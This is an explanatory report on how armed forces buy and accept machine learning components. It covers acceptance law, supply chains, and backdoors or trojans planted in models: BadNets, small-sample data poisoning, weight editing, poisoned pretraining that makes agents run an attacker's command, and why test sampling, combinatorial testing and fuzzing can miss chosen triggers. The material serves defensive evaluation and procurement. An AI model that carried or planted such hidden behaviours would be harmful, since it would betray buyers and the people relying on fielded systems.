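# Acceptance testing of machine learning components in defence procurement against hidden behaviours

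## How armed forces buy, test and accept a machine learning component

Acceptance testing is the checking a buyer does before it formally takes delivered goods, after which it has far fewer ways to return them. Armed forces have long tested trucks, radios and ammunition this way, and they now test machine learning components too. These components are software that recognises objects, recommends targets or summarises reports, and they learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces buy many of these models from companies, often through several tiers of suppliers. Anyone in that chain could plant a hidden behaviour (also called a "backdoor" or "trojan"), which is harmful behaviour deliberately put into a model that appears only under a chosen condition. Where a buyer might notice one depends on what it receives and who examines it before acceptance.

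### The parts of the component

A small surveillance drone might use an object recogniser, a program that marks armoured vehicles in the drone's video. Somebody collects and labels images to make the training data. The model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model an image, compares its answer with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking.

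Suppliers usually start with a base model that another organisation has trained on a large, general collection of images. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set made for the job, such as aerial pictures of tanks. Ordinary software around the model cuts the video into frames, passes them to the model, discards low-confidence answers and draws boxes on the operator's screen.

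An engineer can review ordinary software line by line. Reviewing a trained model this way reveals almost nothing, because the code that runs it is short and could be identical for a model that recognises tanks and one that recognises cats. The two models differ in their weights, and a reader can rarely tell what any one weight does. If a programmer wanted a conventional program to ignore every vehicle with a certain mark on its roof, the program would need an instruction to do so, which might be well disguised but which a reviewer could find. In a trained model, the same rule could be a slight shift in a great many weights.

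Lugo and Davis (2026) argue in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that buyers need to govern training data and upstream models in their own right, because weights can carry a backdoor from someone else's pre-trained model into a fielded system. Exhaustive testing is also impossible, because behaviour varies with inputs and conditions that nobody can list in full.

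### From requirement to fielding

Suppose a United States programme office buys the recogniser as part of the drone, under an ordinary fixed-price contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, then applies. Its Part 46, rewritten in the *FAR Overhaul*, covers quality and acceptance. The office responsible for the technical side specifies how many vehicles in every hundred the recogniser must find, from what height, and how many false alarms it may raise. It also prescribes the inspections and tests. At this point the government has described the performance it wants but has no evidence about any model.

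The prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, may well leave the recogniser to specialists, and several firms can be involved. Verdict reported that the US Navy's Project AMMO, which develops and retrains recognition models for underwater drones, used five commercial vendors. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) described one of them, Domino Data Lab, as working with partners on mine countermeasures and a growing set of other tasks.

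The firm that trains the model has the best evidence about it, namely the images, the labels, the training settings and the name of the base model. The government has no direct contract with that firm, which works for the prime contractor or for another subcontractor. Under Part 46, government inspectors check subcontracted work only when the government's interest requires it. If the prime contractor already has certificates or test records on file, inspectors normally visit the subcontractor only occasionally, to verify those documents. The prime contractor remains responsible for all work under the contract.

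The contractor tests the component first. The standard inspection clause, *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), requires the contractor to run its own inspection system, to offer only goods that have passed it, and to keep complete records that the government can see during the contract. For the recogniser, these records would include scores on the contractor's own test images, but they need not include the training data or the history of the base model unless the contract requires them.

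Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification while it is still being developed. The best evidence comes from an independent test dataset, which the buyer's testers keep from the developer. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes the use of such data in Project Maven, a Department of Defense programme that applies computer vision to intelligence imagery. One company built a system that ran vendors' models against withheld data and cut the time for an evaluation from months to hours. A vendor cannot tune its model to images it has never seen, so the resulting score is a fairer measure of accuracy than the vendor's own. But the study also found that such tools check a model's accuracy in isolation and do not yet fully cover the system around it.

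Operational testing checks whether the drone helps a unit do its work. An independent military organisation runs the tests under realistic conditions, with ordinary soldiers as operators, and keeps the results. These measure mission success, such as whether the patrol found the vehicles in time, so a model's error can go unrecorded if the operator spots what the recogniser missed. Traditionally, a system had to pass developmental testing before operational testing began, and went back to developmental testing if it failed. In 2023 the National Academies committee found no clear line between the two phases for AI, largely because developers keep retraining a model after it enters service. It concluded that the old aircraft-style process fails when applied to AI. The Department of Defense has since issued further test guidance.

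Each model update starts the cycle again. According to Verdict, AMMO's commercial vendors cut the time for an update from six months to a few days. In 2026 the Navy signed a further deal with Domino, worth $99.7 million. *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*, in Tom's Hardware, linked the deal to Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief executive said that drones trained on Russian mines could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". Fast updates have obvious military value, but each one produces new weights, and the test results on file are for the old ones. For systems that perform mission-critical or safety-critical tasks, the National Academies committee wanted an operational test before each substantive update, though it expected the tests to get shorter with later versions.

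### Acceptance as a legal act

Under Part 46 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, acceptance is the act by which an authorised representative "assumes ownership of existing identified supplies tendered" or approves services, and acknowledges that they conform to the contract. The contracting officer is responsible for acceptance and ordinarily signs only after the government's quality checks are complete. Depending on the contract, acceptance can come before, at or after delivery, so a programme may own the first drones before operational testing ends.

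The FAR is being rewritten. The Department of Defense adopted the new text on 1 February 2026, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* by the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking began on 23 June, and Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* warns that contractors may hold contracts under the old and new text at the same time. The most important inspection clause still has its 1996 wording.

Under paragraph (k) of that clause, acceptance is conclusive "except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or where the contract provides otherwise. If an exception applies, the government can make the contractor correct or replace the goods at no extra charge, or repay a fair part of the price. Otherwise, the government's acceptance of the drone stands despite the defect.

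A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have found. For example, Stewart & Stevenson built medium trucks for the Army that passed every test in the contract, but their driveshafts began to fail in late 1997. Engineers traced the failures to a resonance that, by the Army's account, peaked at around 45 miles per hour, well within the speed range the specification required. The Army limited the trucks to 30 miles per hour and ordered the company to refit 11,345 of them, at an estimated cost of $40 million. The company replied that the trucks had passed the tests and the Army had accepted them.

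In *Appeal of Stewart & Stevenson Services, Inc* (2000), Judge Ting, writing for the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, refused to decide for the company without a hearing. "Passing all of the contract tests does not establish that no defects existed," he wrote, since otherwise the exception for latent defects would have no effect. He did not decide whether this defect was latent. A Department of Defense test report had called the vibration analysis that should have revealed the defect "fairly standard and inexpensive", but an Army engineer swore that the analysis would have been long and arduous for anyone who did not already know where to look.

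Like the resonance at 45 miles per hour, a hidden behaviour appears only under certain conditions. Any driver would sooner or later reach that speed, but an adversary can choose a condition that nobody meets by accident.

How a board would treat a hidden behaviour in a model is partly guesswork, but older cases collected in *Latent Defects*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, give some idea. Sixteen undersized bolts among the 11,967 in a structure counted as a latent defect because a visual check was reasonable in the circumstances, even though a torque wrench would have found them. The wrong metal in a part did not count as latent, because the government had a laboratory that could analyse metals and had not used it. Boards also expect more testing of an item that is critical or that the contract specifies in detail. A buyer that cannot find a hidden behaviour by any reasonable method therefore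 keeps its legal claim, but as detection tools become common, a buyer that doesn't use them may lose its claim.

Under Ting, which took the principle from an earlier case, *United Technologies*, the contract's specifications are the standard for deciding whether a defect exists. A recogniser that finds 95 per cent of armoured vehicles but ignores every vehicle with a certain roof marking arguably meets a contract that requires it to find 90 per cent. A buyer that wants a remedy should therefore have the contract prohibit such behaviour. It should also keep a copy of the weights it accepted, since it has to prove that the defect was present at acceptance. If the prime contractor planted the behaviour, the government would naturally rely on the fraud exception. If a subcontractor or the maker of the base model planted it without the prime contractor's knowledge, the government would more likely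 have to argue latent defect.

Two other FAR provisions suit models fairly well. Part 46 defines "complex items" as those with quality characteristics "not wholly visible in the end item". The parties must establish the conformity of such items step by step, through controls during purchasing and manufacture, and the contracts need higher-level quality standards. A trained model fits the definition closely, but the regulation's example standards, such as ISO 9001, are general or industrial and contain nothing specific to training data. A warranty can also preserve the buyer's right to have defects corrected for a set period after acceptance, whether or not the defects were latent. Warranties are optional, but the factors an official must weigh include the difficulty of detecting defects before acceptance.

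All of these remedies determine who pays for the repair only after somebody has discovered the behaviour, and with a weapon that discovery may come in combat.

### Commercial routes into military use

The drone contract follows the traditional route, in which the government specifies what it wants and a contractor builds it. Many models now arrive as commercial products, which Part 46 treats differently. Before the seller offers a commercial product, the government must rely on the seller's existing quality system instead of its own inspection and testing, unless the market customarily allows inspection during production. For a commercial service, the government must rely on the seller for all testing before the service is offered. It can still inspect what arrives.

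Users of a hosted service send text or images to a model on remote servers and get answers back, and the buyer normally receives no weights to examine. The Department of Defense's main example is GenAI.mil, a portal that had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. It offered Google's Gemini first. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, wrote that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing.

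In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In May 2026, under its newer name, the War Department, it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute with the department over limits on military use.

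*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that illustrates what sellers know and the buyer may not. Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report who has access to their weights and training, any sabotage of their data or models, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as the theft of weights.

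A drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link needs a model that runs on board rather than a hosted one. A contractor can save a great deal of work by starting from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, then fine-tuning it and shipping it inside the product. The buyer can examine the weights if the contract gives it access, but information about the model's early training may be held by an organisation that has no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

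To look for rules that would close this gap, Lugo and Davis traced an imaginary targeting system through the planning documents of the department's software acquisition process and its supplementary guidance. They found explicit direction on testing but only partial direction on security and traceability. There was no clear requirement to vet third-party foundation models (large base models that serve many uses) or to keep a record tying each release to its data, training settings and weights. One analyst did all the coding, so these findings are expert judgements more than measurements. If they are right, a programme office whose recogniser misses a tank may be unable to tell whether the cause was a software exploit, poisoned training data, tampered weights or an untrustworthy base model.

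## What a hidden behaviour is and who could insert it

A recogniser that misses a tank may simply be a bad recogniser. Whether the miss is the work of a hidden behaviour depends largely on the trigger, the input feature, phrase, date or context that switches such a behaviour on. Four conditions have to hold:

- Without the trigger, the component performs about as well as an honestly made one.
- With the trigger, its output changes in a way that harms the buyer.
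- Whoever inserted the behaviour controls the trigger, or can foresee when it will occur.
- Someone put the behaviour there deliberately and kept it from the buyer.

The official US definition is similar. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *trojan* describes "a malicious modification to a model that is difficult to detect" and that takes effect "upon a signal from an attacker". It adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use. A common trigger would worsen the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious.

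The attacker does not always have to supply the trigger for a hidden behaviour. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from the research agency of the US intelligence community, describes a hypothetical model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian, which an enemy could exploit by sewing on a patch. But the documentation of TrojAI, the programme IARPA launched in 2019 to find such behaviours, also allows for triggers that exist naturally and appear only when the adversary wants the AI to misbehave. For example, the name of a strait could serve as a trigger if the adversary expects to fight only there.

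Researchers measure how well a planted behaviour works by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the behaviour appears. If a tester shows the recogniser 200 marked vehicles and it misses 180 of them, the rate is 90 per cent. A recogniser without the planted behaviour would miss a few too, so careful experimenters run the same images through one for comparison. Only someone who knows the trigger can measure the rate. In published experiments, the researchers know it, nearly always because they planted the behaviour themselves, but a buyer does not.

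### Borderline cases

Unintended faults are the hardest to tell apart from sabotage. If the training images contained hardly any vehicles in snow, the recogniser may miss most of them in winter, which from outside looks much like a hidden behaviour triggered by snow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, describes false alarms as a major problem throughout the programme, because detectors kept flagging models that merely made mistakes.

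Drift is a related fault that develops after delivery. The model stays the same while the world changes, for example when an army adopts a new vehicle. An enemy can cause drift on purpose by repainting its tanks, but doing so puts nothing into the model.

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model picks up from its data without anyone intending it. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Some researchers call this a backdoor too. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), for example, uses the word for an attack that alters neither training data nor weights. Under the four conditions, that is an attack on a weakness, because nobody inserted anything.

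The same goes for an adversarial example, an input altered to fool an honestly trained model. The attacker starts after training has finished and searches for an alteration that happens to work. In tests the result can look identical to a hidden behaviour. Researchers have also used adversarial patterns as triggers for planted behaviours, which makes the two even harder to tell apart.

Malware in a model file is also deliberate and concealed, but it differs from a hidden behaviour because the harm comes from the file, whatever the weights have learned. Some file formats can carry program code that runs when a user loads the model. Reese and colleagues mention malicious files of this kind in a public model repository, and note that these files did not rely on hidden triggers. A model can also produce a harmful command itself, even when its file is free of malware. *Trained to betray* (Minnich,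 Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security study, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

A language model may favour its supplier's government. If it gives that government's view of a border dispute to everyone who asks, the bias has no trigger, and any tester who raises the subject will see it. Such a bias can still be deliberate. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models trained on text containing traces of planted material that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to prefer the planted favourite without any trigger, although the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed much of the effect. A model that gives sound military advice about everywhere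 except one strait is harder to classify. The subject acts as a trigger, and whether the behaviour counts as hidden depends on whether somebody intended it or the model merely absorbed it from a censored press.

Finally, a vendor may build in a refusal and disclose it, for instance by stating in the contract that its model will not help select targets. Such a refusal is deliberate, depends on context and may well obstruct a mission, but the buyer knows about it and can test it, negotiate or buy elsewhere. The limits on military use in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense were disclosed in this way, whatever their status under procurement law. The same refusal could qualify as a hidden behaviour if the vendor concealed it.

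The condition of intent is hard to establish because testers cannot determine it from the model's weights. Testing can at best show that a model misbehaves under some narrow condition. Showing that a person arranged this takes labels, logs, emails or a confession. The difference doesn't matter to the drone's crew, but it matters to the buyer, because an accidental fault calls for a repair, while sabotage casts doubt on everything else the supplier has delivered.

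### BadNets

The idea that a supplier could sell a model with a hidden behaviour goes back at least to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper describes a hypothetical buyer who sends a model's design to an outside firm for training, then checks the returned weights on images the firm has never seen. The buyer accepts the model if its accuracy reaches an agreed target. Military buyers use independent test datasets in almost the same way.

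Gu and colleagues took a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs, added copies in which the sign carried a small sticker and the label was wrong, and trained a standard recogniser on the mixture. They made three versions, with stickers showing a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The three versions averaged 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0 per cent for a recogniser trained without the altered copies. When a stop sign carried the relevant sticker, each version labelled it a speed-limit sign more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the recogniser labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

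The version with the bomb sticker was not perfectly disguised. It recognised only 76.3 per cent of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3 per cent for the recogniser without the hidden behaviour. A buyer who had set a target for each type of sign might have rejected it without knowing the cause of the low score.

The researchers also tested whether a planted behaviour survives when a buyer retrains the model for a new job. They took a sabotaged recogniser of American signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. It scored 74.9 per cent on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent scored by an equivalent model without the planted behaviour. With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent. Retraining had weakened the behaviour without removing it, though it left the earlier layers unchanged, as was common practice at the time.

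### Routes into a model

Gu and colleagues controlled all of training, whereas most people who might want to sabotage a military model would control much less. Reese and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the data, the weights or the architecture, meaning the arithmetic steps the model performs.

An inserter can poison the data without touching the model, as long as they have a way to get examples into somebody else's training set. Sometimes the images can be genuine. In what Reese and colleagues call a semantic backdoor, the trigger is something that occurs naturally in the pictures, such as a red car, and the inserter falsifies only the labels. An inspector would find nothing odd in the images alone, but might notice the problem by comparing them with their labels.

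Editing the weights requires read and write access to the model file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists people who could have it: a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publisher's account, or someone who intercepts the file between a download site and the user. None of them needs the original training data. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (2026) reported that Microsoft researchers had planted a behaviour in a language model by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. Hosting sites are also vulnerable. According to Reese and colleagues, researchers at the security firm Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing them. So even a perfect record of how a model was trained cannot rule out later tampering if nobody can show that the delivered file is the one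 that came out of training.

Altering the architecture is rarer. The inserter hides the behaviour in one of the model's standard building blocks, so they must supply the design or the code that implements it. The buyer in *BadNets* fixed the design in advance, which ruled this out. Code review is more useful against altered architectures than against poisoned data or edited weights.

*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) instead distinguishes attackers by their access. Attackers who supply the model control its release but may leave detectable traces in it. Those who poison data are stealthier, but they depend on someone else's training run to implant the behaviour.

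### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needed as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. For a large language model, that is far more text than most outsiders could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that the amount needed grows with the training data.

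They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received an amount of text suited to its size, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

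Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the phrase. To test for this planted behaviour, the researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

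One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to succeed, but 250 were enough at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference, even though the 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

The behaviour was harmless by design, since a model that produces gibberish is only a nuisance and users would notice at once. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code. Two smaller experiments in the study go a little further. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger had no effect, so a tester who tried one would not have found the behaviour. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned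 a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviours planted this early survive the later training that every commercial model goes through, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text, then turned the models into computer-operating agents using only clean data. When test requests contained a file path with a certain company's name, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of requests. The rate for a single attempt is lower. With an artificial string of symbols as the trigger, the 32-attempt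 figure was 10.5 per cent. On a separate set of ordinary requests, the command never appeared, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a behaviour planted during fine-tuning. The two findings involve different behaviours, models and stages of insertion, so both can be right. The safe reading for a buyer is that further training sometimes deactivates a hidden behaviour but cannot be relied on to do so.

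Outsiders would still have to get their documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues simulated posting comments on public web pages and tracked them through developers' filters. They estimated that an attempt on a randomly chosen page had about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the final data. At roughly that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. An attacker could do this by automating the comments.

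### Who has the access

| Possible inserter | Training data | Weights | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor that trains the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the buyer fixes it |
| Vendor's employee | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |
| Data-labelling subcontractor | The part it labels | No | No |
| Publisher of an open base model | Yes, for the base model | Yes, until others copy it | Yes |
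| Foreign state | Through a supplier or the public web | Through a supplier, a stolen account or an intercepted download | Through a supplier |

The vendor has the most access and the most to lose, since discovery would probably end its government business. A single employee has less to lose. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the company's model training by tampering with code. Little is known about the incident, but it suggests even a junior insider can do damage.

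Labelling firms probably deserve more attention than they get. They may employ many people on simple tasks, and a deliberately false label looks like a careless mistake. Souly and colleagues say that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that few researchers have studied how feasible this is.

A foreign state could recruit any of these people, put pressure on a company within its jurisdiction, or work from outside through the web. It is unknown whether any state has done so. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and their own detectors had found no coordinated attack among models in public repositories. This is only moderately reassuring, because the detectors miss some triggers and a behaviour made for one military customer is unlikely to appear in a public repository.

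### Three cases

Three invented purchases, cases A, B and C, put these inserters into realistic supply chains.

In case A, a prime contractor honestly trains the surveillance drone's object recogniser on aerial photographs labelled by a subcontractor. Someone at the subcontractor labelled every vehicle with a certain roof marking as empty ground, so the recogniser learns to ignore such vehicles. NIST has illustrated the same effect with an aircraft that goes undetected when it parks beside a red X. The enemy can trigger this behaviour by painting the marking on its vehicles. The best evidence of the tampering is in the subcontractor's labels.

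In case B, a contractor builds a tool that drafts supply and movement plans by fine-tuning a foreign company's open-weight language model on clean military documents. The buyer can obtain all the weights but not the original training data. The publisher, one of its employees, its government or a stranger on the web could have planted a hidden behaviour in the original model. The trigger might be a place name, and the harm might be a plan that is slightly too slow. This is harder to recognise as an error than a missed tank, because officers can disagree about whether a plan is poor.

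In case C, a vendor supplies a frontier model on a classified network and replaces it several times a year. The buyer uses the model but does not receive its weights. The most likely inserter is an employee of the vendor, though poisoned web text could also have reached the training data. Each replacement is another chance to insert a hidden behaviour. An outsider would struggle to send a signal into a classified network, so the trigger would more likely be something that occurs there anyway, such as a date or a phrase common in operational orders.

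## What a passed test shows about an input that was never tried

Suppose government testers run the recogniser from the drone in case A on 10,000 aerial pictures of vehicles. It does well, and nobody notices anything odd. Whether this result is evidence of how the recogniser would handle a vehicle with the inserter's roof marking depends on how often the marking appears in the pictures.

### What sampling can show

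Let p be the share of possible test pictures that contain the trigger, and suppose the testers draw n pictures independently. Each picture lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, and all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one picture contains it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one vehicle in a hundred carried the marking, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 pictures included it.

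Testers rarely know the failure rate p, so they ask how high it could be before n tests without a failure became implausible. Setting the probability of that result, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Under this rule, which statisticians call the rule of three, zero failures in n tests bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

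*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact formula, N = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p), where N is the number of tests that must all be passed, p is the failure rate to be ruled out and c is the desired confidence. The paper applies it to software that estimates customers' ages in shops. To show with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than one in 200 under-age customers as adults, the software must judge about 600 under-age faces without a mistake. For one in 500, it must judge about 1,500.

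| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of having met a one-in-a-billion trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1 in 670,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 95% |

Ten thousand tests without a failure put an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. A trigger that occurs once in a billion test inputs would cause failures far less often than that, so the tests would almost certainly miss it. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. A computer that handled 1,000 pictures a second could run them in about five weeks, but it would be hard to collect three billion different pictures of vehicles.

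Real tests provide weaker evidence than the table suggests. The formula assumes independent tests, but a drone's camera records 10,000 frames in under six minutes, all over the same ground in the same weather. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat the formula as a rule of thumb, partly because some faces are much harder to judge than others. A recogniser also never completes a test without errors. If it ordinarily misses 5 per cent of vehicles, it will miss about 500 of the 10,000, and an extra miss caused by a roof marking would look like the others.

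### Why the bound fails in use

The bound holds for the test distribution, the mix of inputs that the tests drew on, but in use the enemy chooses the mix. If it paints the marking on every vehicle in a battalion, the trigger's frequency there rises from one in a billion to 100 per cent. With an attack success rate of 90 per cent, the recogniser then misses nine vehicles out of ten, a miss rate 3,000 times the bound that the testers correctly calculated.

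Better statistics can solve only part of this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. The method updates the bound after every test, and the developer can stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. On records of real coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to get the bound below 10 per cent.

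The method also works when the mix of inputs in the tests differs from the mix in use, provided the difference is limited and the testers know how large it is. They then give more weight to failures on inputs that the tests underrepresent, so a failure in snow would count tenfold if snow were ten times as common in use as in the tests. But if a marking appears on one vehicle in a billion in the tests and on every second vehicle during an attack, failures on marked vehicles would need a weight of 500 million, and the buyer doesn't know that the marking matters. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" when the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, because past draws then carry no information about future ones.

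*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly assumes that future queries will resemble past ones when it extrapolates from small tests to the far larger number of queries a model will receive in service. In case B, an inserter could defeat these forecasts by making the planning tool's hidden behaviour trigger only for a place where nobody has yet planned an operation.

### Covering combinations

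Testers can use combinatorial testing to produce rare combinations deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. They list the factors that might matter, give each a few values, and construct tests that include every combination of values for any two or three factors at least once. For the recogniser, the factors might include vehicle type, paint, ground, season, camera height and time of day.

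With 20 factors of 5 values each, there are 5^20 complete combinations, or about 95 trillion. The factors form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 value pairs to cover. They also form 1,140 groups of three, each with 125 combinations, which makes 142,500 value triples. Each test sets all 20 factors, so it covers 190 value pairs at once. *Combinatorial Testing*, by Bryce, Lei and colleagues, reports that as few as 45 tests can cover all 4,750 value pairs.

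The case for testing only small combinations of variables comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in the NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, found that the failures in the programs studied depended on at most six interacting variables. In one NASA application, single values triggered 67 per cent of the failures, pairs brought the total to 93 per cent, and triples to 98 per cent. They warn that testing pairs alone may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs, or more. This evidence concerns accidental faults, whereas someone who plants a hidden behaviour and knows that the buyer tests combinations of six variables can choose a trigger that needs seven.

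Combinatorial testing has worked against deliberate triggers in computer chips. Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, added malicious circuits to a simulated encryption module with a 128-bit input. A typical circuit switched on when eight particular bits formed a chosen pattern. There are about 366 trillion such patterns, and 17,544 tests cover them all. Tests that covered combinations at least as long as the trigger set off the circuit every time.

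Random tests did about as well, as expected from the sampling formula. A random input matches a given eight-bit pattern once in 256 tries on average, so 17,544 of them should match it about 69 times. In the experiments the count ranged from 62 to 82. Although the trigger was hard to guess, it was common enough for random tests to hit it many times. Unlike a buyer of a recogniser, the testers also had a complete list of the inputs and a trusted version of the module to compare outputs with.

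No complete list of factors exists for a photograph. According to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), testers must also reduce continuous quantities such as brightness to a finite set of values. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), which applied the method to simulated driving, notes that the tests can miss a fault that depends on more factors than they combine. The method catches a trigger only if it combines factors the tester listed. If roof markings are not among the 20 factors, the recogniser could pass all 95 trillion combinations and still ignore a marked tank.

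Testers could try a longer list of markings, but they could not cover combinations of markings as efficiently as in tests of on/off variables. NIST's *Semiconductor Design Verification Technical Plan* gives an example in which 71 tests cover all 1.3 billion three-way combinations of 1,000 on/off variables. So few tests are enough because each one sets all 1,000 variables at once, with many of them switched on, whereas a vehicle roof has no room for hundreds of markings.

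### Fuzzing and comparing models

Fuzz testing alters inputs automatically, often many thousands of times, and records which ones cause problems. It can find backdoors in conventional programs. *ROSA* (2025) describes a tool that looks for pairs of inputs that take similar paths through a program's code but lead it to make different kinds of request to the operating system. An image recogniser typically performs the same arithmetic on every picture and makes no special request when it misses a tank, so there is no such difference to detect.

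Fuzzing a neural network means looking for inputs that it gets wrong. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) starts with pictures that the network classifies correctly and changes the brightness or contrast, or adds fog, rain or blur. It uses measurements of the network's internal responses to steer the search towards unfamiliar behaviour. The method finds real weaknesses, since retraining on the failures raised accuracy on other altered pictures by an average of 77 percentage points. But a fuzzer can find a trigger only if its alterations can produce it, and none of these alterations would add a painted cross to a roof. The search is therefore limited to the kinds of alteration the tester thought of, unless it can use the weights to work out what to look for.

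In differential testing, testers give the same inputs to several models built for the same job and examine the disagreements. The method in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022) also generates inputs on which supposedly similar models diverge. Testers compare the models' outputs with each other, so nobody has to label the pictures first, and a buyer can use far more of them, including footage from the front. The test can reveal a hidden behaviour only if at least one picture contains the trigger and its effect stands out from disagreements caused by ordinary errors. Two recognisers that each miss 5 per cent of vehicles independently would disagree about roughly 950 vehicles in 10,000.

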